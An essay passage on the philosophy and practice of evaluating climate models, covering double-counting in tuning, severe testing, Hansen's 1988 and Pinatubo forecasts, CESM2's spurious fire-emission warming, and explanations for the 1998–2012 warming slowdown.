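Steele and Werndl argue that climate scientists already use the same data both to adjust models and to test them. Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) compared simulations that included both natural and human influences with simulations that included only human ones. They varied the aerosol forcing from 0 to −3 watts per square metre and the climate sensitivity from 1 to 5 °C, and checked the results against past surface temperatures worldwide and in each hemisphere. The best-fitting simulations all included natural influences and had an aerosol forcing weaker than −1.5 watts per square metre. Harvey and Kaufmann had therefore used the same temperatures to narrow down the forcing and to show that natural influences improved the fit.

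Data can also favour a model because the settings it needs are more plausible than its rival's, even if both fit equally well. Steele and Werndl illustrate this with two studies by Reto Knutti and colleagues, from 2002 and 2003, which used different sets of ocean models. The 2003 study also represented the carbon cycle. Both initially assumed that the forcing from aerosols' effects on clouds was probably near −1 watt per square metre, with a standard deviation of 1. Comparison with the record gave both the same likely range, −1.5 to 0.2, so the data favoured neither. If the 2002 models had needed a forcing between −2.7 and −1 to fit the record, the data would have favoured the 2003 models.

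This case is weaker than Harvey and Kaufmann's because the favourable result is hypothetical. The preference would also have been small: under the starting assumption, the two ranges have probabilities of about 0.58 and 0.46, a ratio of less than 1.3 to one.

Hourdin and colleagues describe the American model GFDL CM3, which warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols cooled the climate strongly through their effect on clouds. Researchers could make the warming more realistic by lowering the droplet size at which cloud water starts turning into rain, but only by setting it below what observations supported. By Steele and Werndl's reasoning, a fit that requires such an implausible value gives the model little support.

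### Evidence that scientists already know

Even if scientists may use the same data to adjust and test a model, which is called double-counting, Steele and Werndl warn that they should not let the same evidence raise their confidence twice. In their example, a detective suspects a rich lady because of an expensive earring and some hair at the crime scene. The detective cannot then cite the same earring and hair as grounds for being surer of her guilt. Climate scientists would make this mistake if they favoured a model because it matched the warming and then treated that match as a further reason to trust it.

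The remedy is to judge how probable each model would have seemed without the temperature record, and then use the record once to evaluate the model. This is hard because everyone who builds a climate model knows roughly how much the world has warmed. Published models have also been through a selection process that nobody fully documented.

The philosopher Mathias Frisch replied to Steele and Werndl in 2015 with a more moderate version of the usual view. He argued that in some cases, including the tuning of climate models, a successful prediction supports a model more than a fit to data modellers already had. A related worry is that modellers may choose parameter values that compensate for structural errors elsewhere in the model. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, cite Frisch on this worry and agree that scientists are right to distrust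 such tuning. They say that any gain in fit has to outweigh the loss in physical plausibility. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem, since both allow that a fit achieved with an implausible parameter value gives a model little support.

### Holding data back

In the same paper, Steele and Werndl look at statistical methods that do not use prior probabilities. Fingerprint studies like those of sulphate, for instance, openly double-count, because researchers use the same record both to estimate a forcing's effect and as evidence that the forcing belongs in the explanation.

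In cross-validation, researchers tune the model to all but one of the data points, predict the one they left out and measure the error. They repeat this for every point and average the errors. In the invented example, the linear model tuned to the first two numbers predicts the third exactly, while the quadratic model predicts 10 or 11 instead of 7.

Steele and Werndl argue that cross-validation partly supports each side. Each round tests the model only on data that were not used to tune it in that round, as the usual view requires. But over all the rounds, every data point is used both to tune the model and to test it, which the usual view rules out.

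Cross-validation would be hard to apply to a global climate model. It assumes that the data points are independent, and successive years of global temperature are not, since one El Niño can affect two of them. Developers also cannot fully hold back a decade they already know about, because they could leave it out of an automated search but not out of their earlier decisions about which processes to include.

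### Would the model have failed if it were wrong?

On Mayo's account of severe testing, a match between a hypothesis and data is good evidence for the hypothesis if the match would probably have been worse had the hypothesis been false, regardless of when scientists used the data. Steele and Werndl point out that a match with data used for tuning can sometimes meet this standard, while a match with data not used for tuning may not. In 2013, the philosopher Joel Katzav used Mayo's approach to examine the IPCC's case that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since 1950, as an alternative to assigning the claim a probability.

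The total warming since the nineteenth century is only a weak test of the hypothesis that the Hamburg model's response to greenhouse gases is about right. A model with too high a sensitivity could have produced the same total with stronger aerosol cooling, as Kiehl's comparison of older models suggested.

Mauritsen and Roeckner checked this possibility with a much simpler model that imitates the full one. With a sensitivity of 7 °C and everything else unchanged, it warmed by about 0.5 °C more than the real world did. Strengthening the aerosol forcing from −0.65 to about −1.5 watts per square metre made the total warming match observations. But the simulated world was then too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s, because aerosol cooling levelled off after the 1970s. The same problem of timing exposed the error in the American model CM4.0.

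The timing of the warming is therefore a more severe test than the total, at least against this rival. The rate at which the planet was gaining heat would not have separated the two versions of the simple model. For 2011, the model gave 0.76 watts per square metre with the normal sensitivity and 0.80 with the high one, both within the uncertainty of the value measured for 2005 to 2015, 0.71 ± 0.10. The timing does not exclude every rival either, because, as Mauritsen and Roeckner note, a sensitive model could still follow the observed curve if the geographical pattern of ocean warming held back the global temperature for a time.

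Severe testing seems the most useful of these standards for climate models, because it requires researchers to check whether the temperature record would have revealed particular errors. Its weakness is that they can only check for errors they have thought of.

### What scientists say about prediction

Frisch's view that prediction counts for more has a long history in philosophy, where it is called predictivism. One argument for it is that nobody can adjust a theory to fit a result that is still unknown, so a successful prediction cannot be ad hoc. Worrall holds that even known facts can fully support a theory if nobody used them to build it. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler finds two versions of this idea in Worrall's work. One depends on whether the fact was actually used to build the theory, and the other on whether the theory has an adjustable number that the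 fact could have fixed.

The two versions can lead to different conclusions about the same climate model. Suppose a team never consults the warming record, but its model has a cloud parameter that strongly affects the simulated warming. A match with the record is fresh evidence under the first version but may not be under the second. The second is easier for outsiders to apply because they can examine a model's parameters but can't directly check whether its developers consulted the record.

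In a study published in 2024, Schindler surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, whom he recruited through mailing lists, social media and department heads. All had a doctorate or were studying for one. Schindler first asked them which kind of evidence is better for a theory.

| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
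| New phenomena correctly predicted | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena explained | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

Most respondents in every group also said that scientists may use ad hoc hypotheses in some circumstances. Only 26 percent of natural scientists thought scientists should never use them. Common conditions were that the hypothesis is testable, that no alternative is available, or that its use is temporary. All three groups agreed most often that a lack of independent support marks a hypothesis as ad hoc, and next most often that having many free parameters does.

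The study shows that the preference for prediction is common among natural scientists but far from universal. It is less informative about tuning, because the question contrasted new phenomena with known ones, and Schindler deliberately left open whether the known ones had been used to build the theory. He also acknowledges that people interested in such questions may have been more likely to take part. A majority of scientists could still be wrong about what counts as good evidence.

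### The price of tuning after a miss

Tuning a model after a miss may well improve it, and the Hamburg team had good reason not to publish a model with a sensitivity of 7 °C. But the total warming since the nineteenth century is no longer much of a test of the new version's response, and the earlier version's excess warming still counts against the approach they started from.

To regain the support lost through tuning, modellers need to test the model against evidence that the tuning did not make easy to match. They could use future temperatures, but a change in the long-term trend takes decades to stand out from internal variability. Hourdin and colleagues suggest testing models with unusually high or low sensitivity against the warming of the mid-twentieth century, or against much older climates such as that of the last ice age.

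Tuning can also make a model harder to improve. If modellers have set its parameters to compensate for an error, correcting that error can at first make the model match observations less well. According to Hourdin and colleagues, this can discourage teams from adopting new ideas.

Tuning also creates a problem for people who use many models together. If most centres tune to the same record, their models will agree more closely without anyone having learned more about the climate. Mauritsen and Roeckner found fewer high-sensitivity models in CMIP3 and CMIP5 than they would expect if sensitivity varied randomly between models. They could not tell whether there were too few models to show the full spread or whether other teams had also discarded versions that warmed too much. If teams did discard them, the range of sensitivities in those ensembles partly reflects what developers were willing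 to publish.

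## Judging old forecasts by the forcings that actually occurred

Old projections are a useful test of climate models because nobody could have tuned a model to temperatures that had not happened yet. But each projection also depended on a guess about future emissions. When critics point to a projection that missed, climate scientists often answer that the guess was wrong and the physics was right. This defence is reasonable in principle, but to use it fairly they have to work out how much of the error came from the wrong guess.

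### Warming per unit of forcing

In 2020 Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, did this for 17 projections that scientists had published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each one with the temperatures observed from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They first compared the warming itself. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as an "implied" transient climate response (TCR):

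implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

This formula rearranges the earlier one for transient warming. They found ΔT/ΔF by fitting a straight line to temperature against forcing, and set F₂ₓ, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, at 3.7 watts per square metre throughout. ΔF includes only human influences, because the formula does not hold just after a volcanic eruption. For the real world, they used five temperature datasets and 1,000 possible histories of the forcing. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 percent range for the difference between the two included zero.

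As issued, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, while four projected too much warming and three too little. After the adjustment for forcing, 14 were consistent. Five of the seven inconsistent projections became consistent, two remained inconsistent, and one that had matched the observations no longer did.

The table gives some of the results, with a skill score for each comparison. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the forecast did no better than a prediction of no change.

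| Projection | Warming as issued | Skill | Warming per unit of forcing | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | Consistent | 0.91 | Too high | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | Too low | 0.19 | Too low | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | Too high | 0.38 | Consistent | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | Too high | 0.48 | Consistent | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | Too low | 0.66 | Too high | 0.28 |
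| IPCC, 1990 | Consistent | 0.63 | Consistent | 0.86 |

The average skill score across all 17 projections was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment, so the adjustment raised the scores of some projections and lowered those of others.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

The best-known miss came from James Hansen's group at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which simulated three futures in *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988). Scenario A had fast growth in greenhouse gases, Scenario C had drastic cuts, and Scenario B was in between. The group thought Scenario B was perhaps the most plausible.

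Scenario B overestimated the later warming by about 54 percent. Its forcing also grew 27 percent faster than the best estimate of the actual forcing. The projected carbon dioxide was close to what occurred, and most of the excess came from methane and from halocarbons, a family of industrial gases that includes the refrigerants known as CFCs. Because F₂ₓ is the same for the model and the observations, it cancels:

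implied TCR (Scenario B) / implied TCR (observed) = 1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

The model therefore warmed about 21 percent too much for each unit of forcing. If the true transient climate response is 1.8 °C, the model's was about 2.2 °C. The wrong guess about gases explains slightly more than half of the overshoot.

Part of the remaining excess comes from comparing the model's air temperatures with observations that use water temperature at sea. According to Hausfather and colleagues, this mismatch makes model trends about 7 percent too high. Correcting for it reduces the excess from 21 to about 13 percent, which is within the uncertainty.

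The climate scientist John Christy concluded from the overshoot that the old model was considerably more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real atmosphere. The website Skeptical Science, which quotes him, replies that the forcing also contributed to the overshoot. Both points are sound. The model's climate sensitivity was 4.2 °C, while today's best estimate is about 3 °C, so a verdict of "consistent" does not mean that the model responded correctly to the forcing.

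The other two scenarios show a weakness in the method. All three came from one model, so they should give about the same implied response. In Scenario A, however, the forcing grew 97 percent faster than the actual forcing, but the warming was only about 62 percent too high. Dividing 1.62 by 1.97 gives 0.82, which makes the same model look 18 percent too weak. When forcing grows that fast, the temperature lags further behind because the ocean warms slowly. In Scenario C, the forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000 while the ocean was still catching up, so the implied response came out too high. The adjustment is therefore reliable only when the projected forcing was close to the actual forcing. Hausfather and colleagues expect the method to work well when forcing grows up to about 1.3 times as fast as it actually did, and Scenario B, at 1.27 times, is close to that limit.

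### An excuse for every miss?

No scenario matches the future exactly, so anyone whose projection fails can say that the forcings differed from those assumed. A critic could fairly object, as Popper would, that a defence which is always available protects the model from every failure.

Scientists estimate the forcings from measurements other than the temperatures the model got wrong. They measure the amounts of methane and CFCs in air samples, and they measure in the laboratory how strongly each gas absorbs heat. If the samples had shown that Scenario B had the right amounts of these gases, the excuse would have failed. The measurements also limit how much of the error the excuse can explain. Scenario B's forcing grew 27 percent too fast, which accounts for roughly 27 percent too much warming, but the scenario projected 54 percent too much.

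Adjusting for the actual forcings can also show that a forecast was accurate for the wrong reasons, as it did for climatologist J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection. Several models of the 1970s included carbon dioxide as the only human influence, so their forcing was too low. They also assumed that the climate adjusts to a forcing at once, ignoring the time the ocean takes to warm, which made their response too strong. The two errors offset each other, and the projected temperatures were about right.

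Nic Lewis, a critic of high estimates of climate sensitivity, wrote in a comment appended to a blog post by the economist Ross McKitrick (2020) that total forcing has grown over 50 percent faster since 1970 than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. A model that included only carbon dioxide and matched both the observed carbon dioxide and the observed warming must therefore have responded more than 50 percent too strongly. According to RealClimate (2019), the success of past projections should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The early models that matched because two errors offset each other do not support that conclusion.

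The defence also excuses errors other than failures to predict human behaviour. To get from emissions to forcing, a modeller has to calculate how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants absorb and how long methane lasts in the air. If the modeller had the right emissions but calculated the wrong concentrations, the error was scientific. Hausfather and colleagues report that most of the projections overestimated carbon dioxide concentrations, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Their method removes such errors whether they came from a wrong guess about the economy or a wrong model of the carbon cycle.

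The first of McKitrick's two statistical objections is that the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo cooled the early part of the comparison period and made the observed trend steeper. When he removed the effects of volcanoes and El Niño, the trend for 1988 to 2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade, compared with 0.28 in Scenario B. But the original and adjusted trends were not significantly different by his own test. He also removed volcanic cooling only from the observations, although Scenario B included eruptions too.

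McKitrick also objects that temperature and forcing behave differently over time, so a straight-line fit between them can look more precise than it is. When he repeated the analysis using year-to-year changes, the ranges became so wide that they included zero, and he concluded that the records are too short to estimate the transient climate response. He may be right that the published ranges are too narrow. But year-to-year changes are mostly internal variability, and he acknowledges that his alternative discards much of the information in the data.

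### The weak point: aerosols

The reply to the critic works well for greenhouse gases, but nobody can measure aerosol forcing by sampling the air at a few remote stations. The particles vary from place to place, and most of their effect comes through clouds.

The assessment of Scenario B depends heavily on the estimate of actual forcing. If the actual forcing grew 17 percent more slowly than the best estimate, the model's response was exactly right. If it grew 27 percent faster, the scenario's forcing matched the actual forcing, and the model's response was 54 percent too strong. The IPCC's range for human forcing since 1750 extends 28 percent either side of its best estimate. The change since 1988 is better known, because greenhouse gases kept increasing while global aerosol cooling had roughly levelled off, so a projection made in 1988 is much easier to judge than one made in 1940 would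 be.

Uncertain forcing also makes the adjusted test easier to pass, because it widens the range for the observed response, which is then more likely to include the model's. William Nordhaus's 1977 projection and Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson's 1981 projection both had too much warming but passed after the adjustment. Their forcings were within the range for the actual forcing, but at the high end, so the correction had some basis. The extra uncertainty probably helped them pass as well.

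The reply fails completely if the aerosol estimate comes from the temperature record. Suppose a researcher assumes a transient climate response of 1.8 °C and works out the forcing that would have produced the observed warming:

ΔF = F₂ₓ × ΔT / 1.8

Putting this ΔF into the formula for implied TCR gives 1.8 °C whatever the observed warming was, so any model with a TCR of 1.8 °C would pass the test.

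### A forecast made before the cooling

After Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, Hansen's group could estimate the eruption's forcing before most of its effect had occurred. Using data presented at a meeting that September, the group judged the forcing to be about 1.7 times that of the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. They then entered it in the same model they had used in 1988.

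*Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, January 1992) predicted that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992, although a developing El Niño might delay the lowest temperature until 1993. It predicted that record warmth would return later in the decade. In June 1992, before the predicted peak, The Christian Science Monitor's *`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* quoted Hansen calling the eruption "an acid test" of his ability to simulate climate.

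The forecast was for about half a degree of cooling. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news report in *Science*, judged it successful once the figures for 1992 were in. *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, by Parker, Wilson and colleagues, found surface cooling of up to 0.5 °C for some months in mid-1992. *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, 1996), an analysis from Hansen's own group, put the maximum cooling at 0.5 °C in September to November 1992. Record warmth did return, and 1998 was the warmest year measured up to then.

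The model cooled somewhat more than the world did, and it failed to predict two mild northern winters, in early 1992 and early 1993, when global temperature was about 0.4 °C above the forecast. Parker and colleagues attributed the mild winters to changes in winds that warmed the continents. Sato and colleagues thought El Niño or ordinary winter variability could also explain them, and did not settle on a cause.

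They did find the cause of another error. Volcanic particles warm the stratosphere, the layer of air they float in, and in the model this warming ended much too soon. The group had assumed that the particles would shrink within about six months, as measurements at one site had suggested after El Chichón. Pinatubo's particles instead grew for about a year, and large particles keep absorbing heat. This input was corrected after the miss, but the correction was based on observations of the particles.

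Because the group published the forecast first, nobody could have tuned the model to the cooling or chosen a convenient forcing. If the world had not cooled, satellite measurements of the particles would have made it hard to blame the forcing. But the forecast was a weak test of the model's long-term response because, as Sato and colleagues point out, the cooling in the first years after an eruption depends only weakly on climate sensitivity. So the same model could forecast Pinatubo well even though it warmed too much in Scenario B.

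### Testing one feedback with the same eruption

A decade later other researchers used Pinatubo to test the water vapour feedback. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, so in models this feedback amplifies any warming or cooling. Some critics doubted that the real feedback was as strong.

In 2002 Soden, Wetherald and colleagues, in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, simulated the eruption with a different model, first normally and then with the feedback switched off. They averaged the cooling from June 1991 to December 1995:

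| | Average cooling |
|---|---|
| Observed | 0.30 °C |
| Model with water vapour feedback | 0.31 °C |
| Model without it | 0.19 °C |

The feedback made the cooling about 60 percent larger, and without it the model could not match the observations. The temperatures alone could not show that this feedback was responsible, because another, such as one from clouds, could have amplified the cooling just as much. But satellites also showed that the air had dried by up to about 3 percent, as the model had calculated.

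The amount of cooling was already known by 2002, so this was not a forecast. It was still a severe test in Mayo's sense, because Soden and colleagues showed that the match would have been much worse without the feedback. They also checked the model's forcing against satellite measurements of sunlight, so a wrong forcing is unlikely to have produced the match. However, their model used fixed clouds, so the experiment did not test how clouds respond to warming, which is where models disagree most.

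### A false jump in the fire record

Researchers can sometimes trace a missed prediction to an input by following that input's effects through the model. CESM2, a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, warmed too much in northern regions after 1997. In *Spurious Late Historical-Era Warming in CESM2 Driven by Prescribed Biomass Burning Emissions* (2022), John Fasullo and colleagues attributed the excess warming to the biomass burning emissions used as an input. An excessive response to greenhouse gases had been another obvious possible cause, because CESM2 has a climate sensitivity of 5.3 °C, compared with 4.1 °C for its predecessor, CESM1.

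CMIP6 supplied every modelling centre with a history of smoke from forest and grass fires. For 1997 to 2014, the history used satellite data, in which smoke varies greatly from year to year. For earlier years, it used fire models and indirect evidence, which gave a much smoother record. This change of data source alone made the year-to-year variability between 40 and 70 degrees north jump fivefold in 1997, although the variation after that date was real.

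More variable smoke can warm the climate even if the total amount stays the same. Smoke particles brighten clouds, as sulphate does, but each additional particle has less effect than the one before. For example, if a cloud's brightness were the square root of the amount of smoke, 100 units every year would give a constant brightness of 10. Alternating between 25 and 175 units would give 5 one year and 13.2 the next, an average of 9.1. The clouds would reflect less sunlight on average, so the surface would warm.

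Fasullo and colleagues tested this explanation by running CESM2 with the same total smoke from 1997 to 2014 but without the year-to-year swings in those latitudes. The extra warming, which had exceeded 1 °C in some places, disappeared. CESM2 then warmed about as much as CESM1 over this period, despite its higher sensitivity. Anyone who had used the original runs to judge CESM2's response to greenhouse gases would have mistaken an error in the smoke input for an error in that response.

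The correction did not always improve the model's match with observations. CMIP6 models appeared to improve on earlier ones by simulating a more realistic loss of Arctic sea ice for each degree of global warming. DeRepentigny, Jahn and colleagues (2022) found in *Enhanced simulated early 21st century Arctic sea ice loss* that more than half of that improvement in CESM came from the jump in the fire record. Scientists who only wanted to protect their model would have had little reason to look for an error that made it look better.

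In DeRepentigny and colleagues' runs of CESM2 with the older CMIP5 inputs, sea ice declined at about the same rate as in CESM1. This showed that the faster decline came from the new inputs, not from changes to the model. According to the data archive Earth System Grid, the second 50 members of a large CESM2 ensemble use smoothed fire emissions. The smoothed record isn't fully realistic either, since fires did vary before 1997. Other CMIP6 models show signs of a similar effect, but Fasullo and colleagues tested only CESM2 and could not rule out industrial aerosols as the cause in the others.

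### New forcing records in CMIP7

CMIP7 provides modelling centres with revised records of greenhouse gases, industrial emissions, fires, sunlight and volcanic particles, including those from small eruptions after 2000. It also moves the end of the historical runs from 2014 to 2021, so researchers can replace the scenarios CMIP6 used for 2015 to 2021 with estimates of the forcings that occurred.

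If a CMIP6 model missed the temperatures of those years because of its inputs, it should come closer when researchers rerun it with the new records. The improvement should appear mainly where the records changed, for instance downwind of a region whose emissions CMIP6 had overstated. If the miss remains, the model's response and internal variability become likelier causes. Modellers need to leave the model itself unchanged for this test, because if they also retune its clouds, they will not know which change improved the match.

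CMIP7 also asks centres for runs with fixed sea temperatures, which measure the forcing that each model produces from the shared inputs. Researchers can then compute each model's warming per unit of its own forcing. Researchers cannot detect errors in the shared records from these runs, but they can look for some by comparing a record's variability before and after each change of data source. This check would have exposed the jump in the fire record before anyone ran a model with it.

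## The slow warming of 1998 to 2012 and its many explanations

In the best-known missed climate prediction of recent decades, Earth's surface warmed much more slowly between 1998 and 2012 than most models had projected. No single fault explains the gap, whereas researchers traced CESM2's excess warming to one faulty input. By 2015 scientists had proposed at least nine kinds of explanation, and good measurements support several of them. But with so many possible causes to choose from, scientists might have accounted for the gap even if the models did respond too strongly to greenhouse gases.

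### How unusual was the gap?

In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC estimated that the world warmed by 0.05 °C per decade from 1998 to 2012, while the CMIP5 models averaged 0.21 °C per decade. The difference over 15 years is about 0.24 °C. Of 114 model runs, 111 showed faster warming than was observed.

The choice of years affects these numbers. A very strong El Niño made 1998 exceptionally hot, so a trend line that starts there is flatter. Lin and Huybers (2016), in *Revisiting Whether Recent Surface Temperature Trends Agree with the CMIP5 Ensemble*, report that in one widely used dataset the trend up to 2014 ranges from 0 to 0.07 °C per decade, depending on which year between 1998 and 2002 it starts.

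In 2013 John Fyfe, Nathan Gillett and Francis Zwiers concluded that the gap between modeled and observed warming was statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce one so large. Lin and Huybers repeated their test with two changes. They made the trend line start from the average difference between models and observations in earlier decades, so that one hot year would tilt it less. They also used a wider measure of chance variation, based on the differences between runs of different models, where Fyfe's group had compared runs of the same model. With both changes, no 15-year period since 1970 differed significantly from the models.

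The second change, to a wider measure, mattered more. When Lin and Huybers kept the steadier trend line but went back to the narrower measure, periods starting between 1998 and 2000 still failed the test. The wider measure includes the models' disagreement about the response, so passing the test with it shows only that the observed warming was within the ensemble's range, not that the average model responded correctly.

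They also found that the agreement did not extend to individual regions. In the eastern tropical Pacific, every run warmed more than the real ocean did.

### Small eruptions

The CMIP5 runs used estimates of the actual forcings up to 2005 and a scenario after that. The modellers had assumed that volcanic particles in the stratosphere would decline to a background level, or to zero, by 2000. Santer, Bonfils and colleagues (2014), in *Volcanic contribution to decadal changes in tropospheric temperature*, counted 17 small eruptions after 1999 that the runs had left out. Each had at most about a tenth of Pinatubo's effect on the optical depth of the stratosphere. Together they increased that optical depth by 4 to 7 percent a year from 2000 to 2009.

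This explanation has independent support. Satellites detected the volcanic particles, and other satellite instruments measured an increase in reflected sunlight over the tropics, as expected from such particles. The effect on temperature was harder to detect. Santer and colleagues found significant cooling of the tropical air after the eruptions of Manam, Tavurvur and Nabro, but only when they processed the data in some ways, and they found none after Sarychev or Merapi.

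The effect was also small. According to three modelling studies that Santer and colleagues cite, the particles missing from the models would have cooled the surface by 0.02 to 0.07 °C by 2010. More realistic volcanic inputs reduced the gap between modelled and observed warming of the lower atmosphere by 2 to 4 percent in one model and 11 to 15 percent in another. As with sulphate, the existence of the cause was much better supported than the size of its effect.

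Santer and colleagues also argued against blaming the models' sensitivity. John Christy had claimed in 2011 that the models were two to three times too sensitive to greenhouse gases. Santer and colleagues replied that models that sensitive should also have overestimated the cooling after the El Chichón and Pinatubo eruptions, and on average they had not. This is a reasonable answer to a claim of an error that large. It is less convincing against an error of 20 or 30 percent, because the cooling after an eruption is only a weak test of sensitivity.

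### The cool Pacific

Many scientists thought the Pacific had contributed more than the volcanoes. In the 2000s, stronger trade winds brought more cold water to the surface of the eastern tropical Pacific. The cooling resembled a long La Niña, the cool phase of ENSO, and was part of a slower fluctuation called the Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation.

Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie tested this explanation in 2013. In a climate model, they set temperatures in the eastern tropical Pacific, about 8 percent of Earth's surface, to match measurements and let the model calculate everything else. The simulated global temperature then followed the record closely, including the slow warming.

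Kosaka and Xie's experiment showed that a model with an ordinary response to greenhouse gases can reproduce the slow warming when its Pacific temperatures match the observed ones. But because they supplied the Pacific cooling, the experiment could not show what caused it. The simulation also produced warming winters in Eurasia, where real winters had cooled.

Other evidence comes from model runs in which the Pacific varied freely. *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 10 of 262 runs, the Pacific happened to enter its cool phase at the same time as the real one, and those 10 runs also showed the slow warming. The models can therefore produce such a period on their own, although a match in 4 percent of runs suggests it should be fairly rare.

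### Adding up the corrections

Several groups estimated the effects separately and added them up. Schmidt, Shindell and Tsigaridis (2014), in *Reconciling warming trends*, considered errors in the volcanic and solar inputs, how models represented aerosols, and the timing of El Niño. They concluded that these factors together may explain most of the gap.

Markus Huber and Reto Knutti reached a similar conclusion the same year. To estimate the effect of ENSO, they searched long simulations with no changes in forcing for stretches that resembled the observed sequence of El Niños and La Niñas. Those stretches cooled by about 0.06 °C. Updated figures for the sun and volcanic particles gave another 0.07 °C of cooling. After these adjustments, a simple model with a transient climate response of about 1.8 °C was consistent with the record.

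The two effects add up to 0.13 °C, slightly more than half of the 0.24 °C gap. Other researchers attributed part of the rest to revised temperature records and to missing measurements in the Arctic, which was warming fast.

### Rerunning a model with new forcings

Outten, Thorne and colleagues (2015) tried a more direct test in *Investigating the recent apparent hiatus in surface temperature increases*. They ran the Norwegian Earth System Model (NorESM) from 1980 to 2012, 30 times with the old CMIP5 forcings and 30 times with newer estimates of nearly all of them.

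Thorne, Outten and colleagues compared the two sets of runs in the second part of *Investigating the recent apparent hiatus in surface temperature increases*. If forcing errors had caused the miss, the new forcings should have slowed the warming after 1998. Instead, the runs with new forcings tended to warm slightly more, although the difference in the global trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). They concluded from the NorESM runs that forcing errors of the kind they had examined could not explain the slow warming, and that internal variability was the main cause.

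Even so, the model matched the record only marginally. The global trend was near the bottom of the range of the runs in three of the five observational datasets and below that range in the other two. Some runs reproduced the cool Pacific and others the cold winters on the northern continents, but no run reproduced all the main features of the period.

### Why the two methods disagree

Outten and colleagues give the average change in each forcing between 1998 and 2012. Multiplying each change by 1.8 / 3.93, as in the formula for transient warming, gives a rough estimate of its effect, though the estimate is probably too large for such brief changes.

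| Input | Change in forcing (W/m²) | Rough effect on temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Volcanic particles | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Human-made aerosols | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| Greenhouse gases | +0.012 | +0.005 |
| Net change as published | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The sun and volcanoes together give a cooling of about 0.07 °C, the same as Huber and Knutti's figure, but the new aerosol estimate cancels most of it. The two studies may therefore agree on the sun and volcanoes, and much of the difference in their conclusions may come from whether each also updated its aerosol estimate.

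A trend also depends on when a forcing changes. The new forcings in NorESM were lower on average over the period but higher at the end, which would tend to increase the warming trend slightly.

Internal variability also makes small effects hard to detect. If the trends of single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of 30 runs has a standard error of σ√(2/30), or about 0.26σ. With an illustrative σ of 0.1 °C per decade, the standard error is about 0.04 °C over 15 years. The experiment could not then have detected a net effect of 0.01 °C, and even the 0.07 °C from the sun and volcanoes would have been less than two standard errors from zero. Chance may have affected the comparison, since more of the runs with new forcings had a strongly warming Pacific.

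Thorne and colleagues also note that NorESM could not calculate some aerosol effects and that the emission figures may have been too low for countries such as China. A later study found that scientists had underestimated the volcanic particles as well. Correcting any of these problems could bring back some of the missing cooling. The NorESM result is therefore good evidence that updating the forcings does not automatically close the gap, though it is only weak evidence that forcing errors contributed nothing.

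### More explanations than the gap needs

Thorne and colleagues list the explanations scientists had published by then:

- Pacific variability
- small eruptions
- a quiet sun
- less water vapour in the stratosphere
- faster heat uptake by the deep ocean
- cuts in CFCs and similar gases
- the effects of human-made aerosols
- changes in winds caused by the loss of Arctic sea ice
- errors in the temperature record

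Several of these explanations can be true at once, but their effects can't simply be added together. A cool Pacific surface and faster heat uptake by the deep ocean are partly the same event, so adding them would count some of the cooling twice. Explaining why the world warmed more slowly than before is also different from explaining why it warmed more slowly than the models projected. Cuts in CFCs may help explain the first but not the second, because the models already included them. In 2013 the IPCC attributed the slower warming in roughly equal measure to internal variability and a weaker forcing trend, but it too was comparing 1998 to 2012 with the period since 1951, not with the models.

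A long list of candidate explanations also makes it easier to explain away a gap that arose by chance. As an invented example, suppose that chance alone has made the models 0.10 °C too warm, and that ten inputs each contain an error that shifts the modelled temperature by 0.05 °C, equally likely to be up or down. Researchers who correct the inputs one at a time and stop as soon as the gap closes will close it 55 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent if they always correct all ten. Researchers who look only for errors that made the models too warm will find five on average, which together account for 0.25 °C, more than twice the gap.

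Every correction in this example is real, and measurements could confirm each one. Independent support for each explanation therefore doesn't protect against a biased search. To avoid the bias, researchers have to decide which inputs to check before they know which way the corrections will go, and then apply all the corrections.

### Would scientists have accepted a correction that widened the gap?

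In the 15 years up to 1998, the world warmed by 0.26 °C per decade, while the models averaged only 0.16 °C, according to the IPCC's 2013 assessment. This gap was about two-thirds as large as the gap from 1998 to 2012 and in the opposite direction, but it attracted far less attention. Over the whole period from 1951 to 2012, the observed and modelled trends differed by only 0.02 °C per decade.

This suggests that the search for explanations was uneven. Some of the difference has an innocent explanation, since critics were citing the slow warming as evidence against climate science and researchers responded. But whatever the motive, an uneven search could still bias the models' inputs. If scientists examine forcings closely only when models run too warm, they will mostly find errors that made the models too warm.

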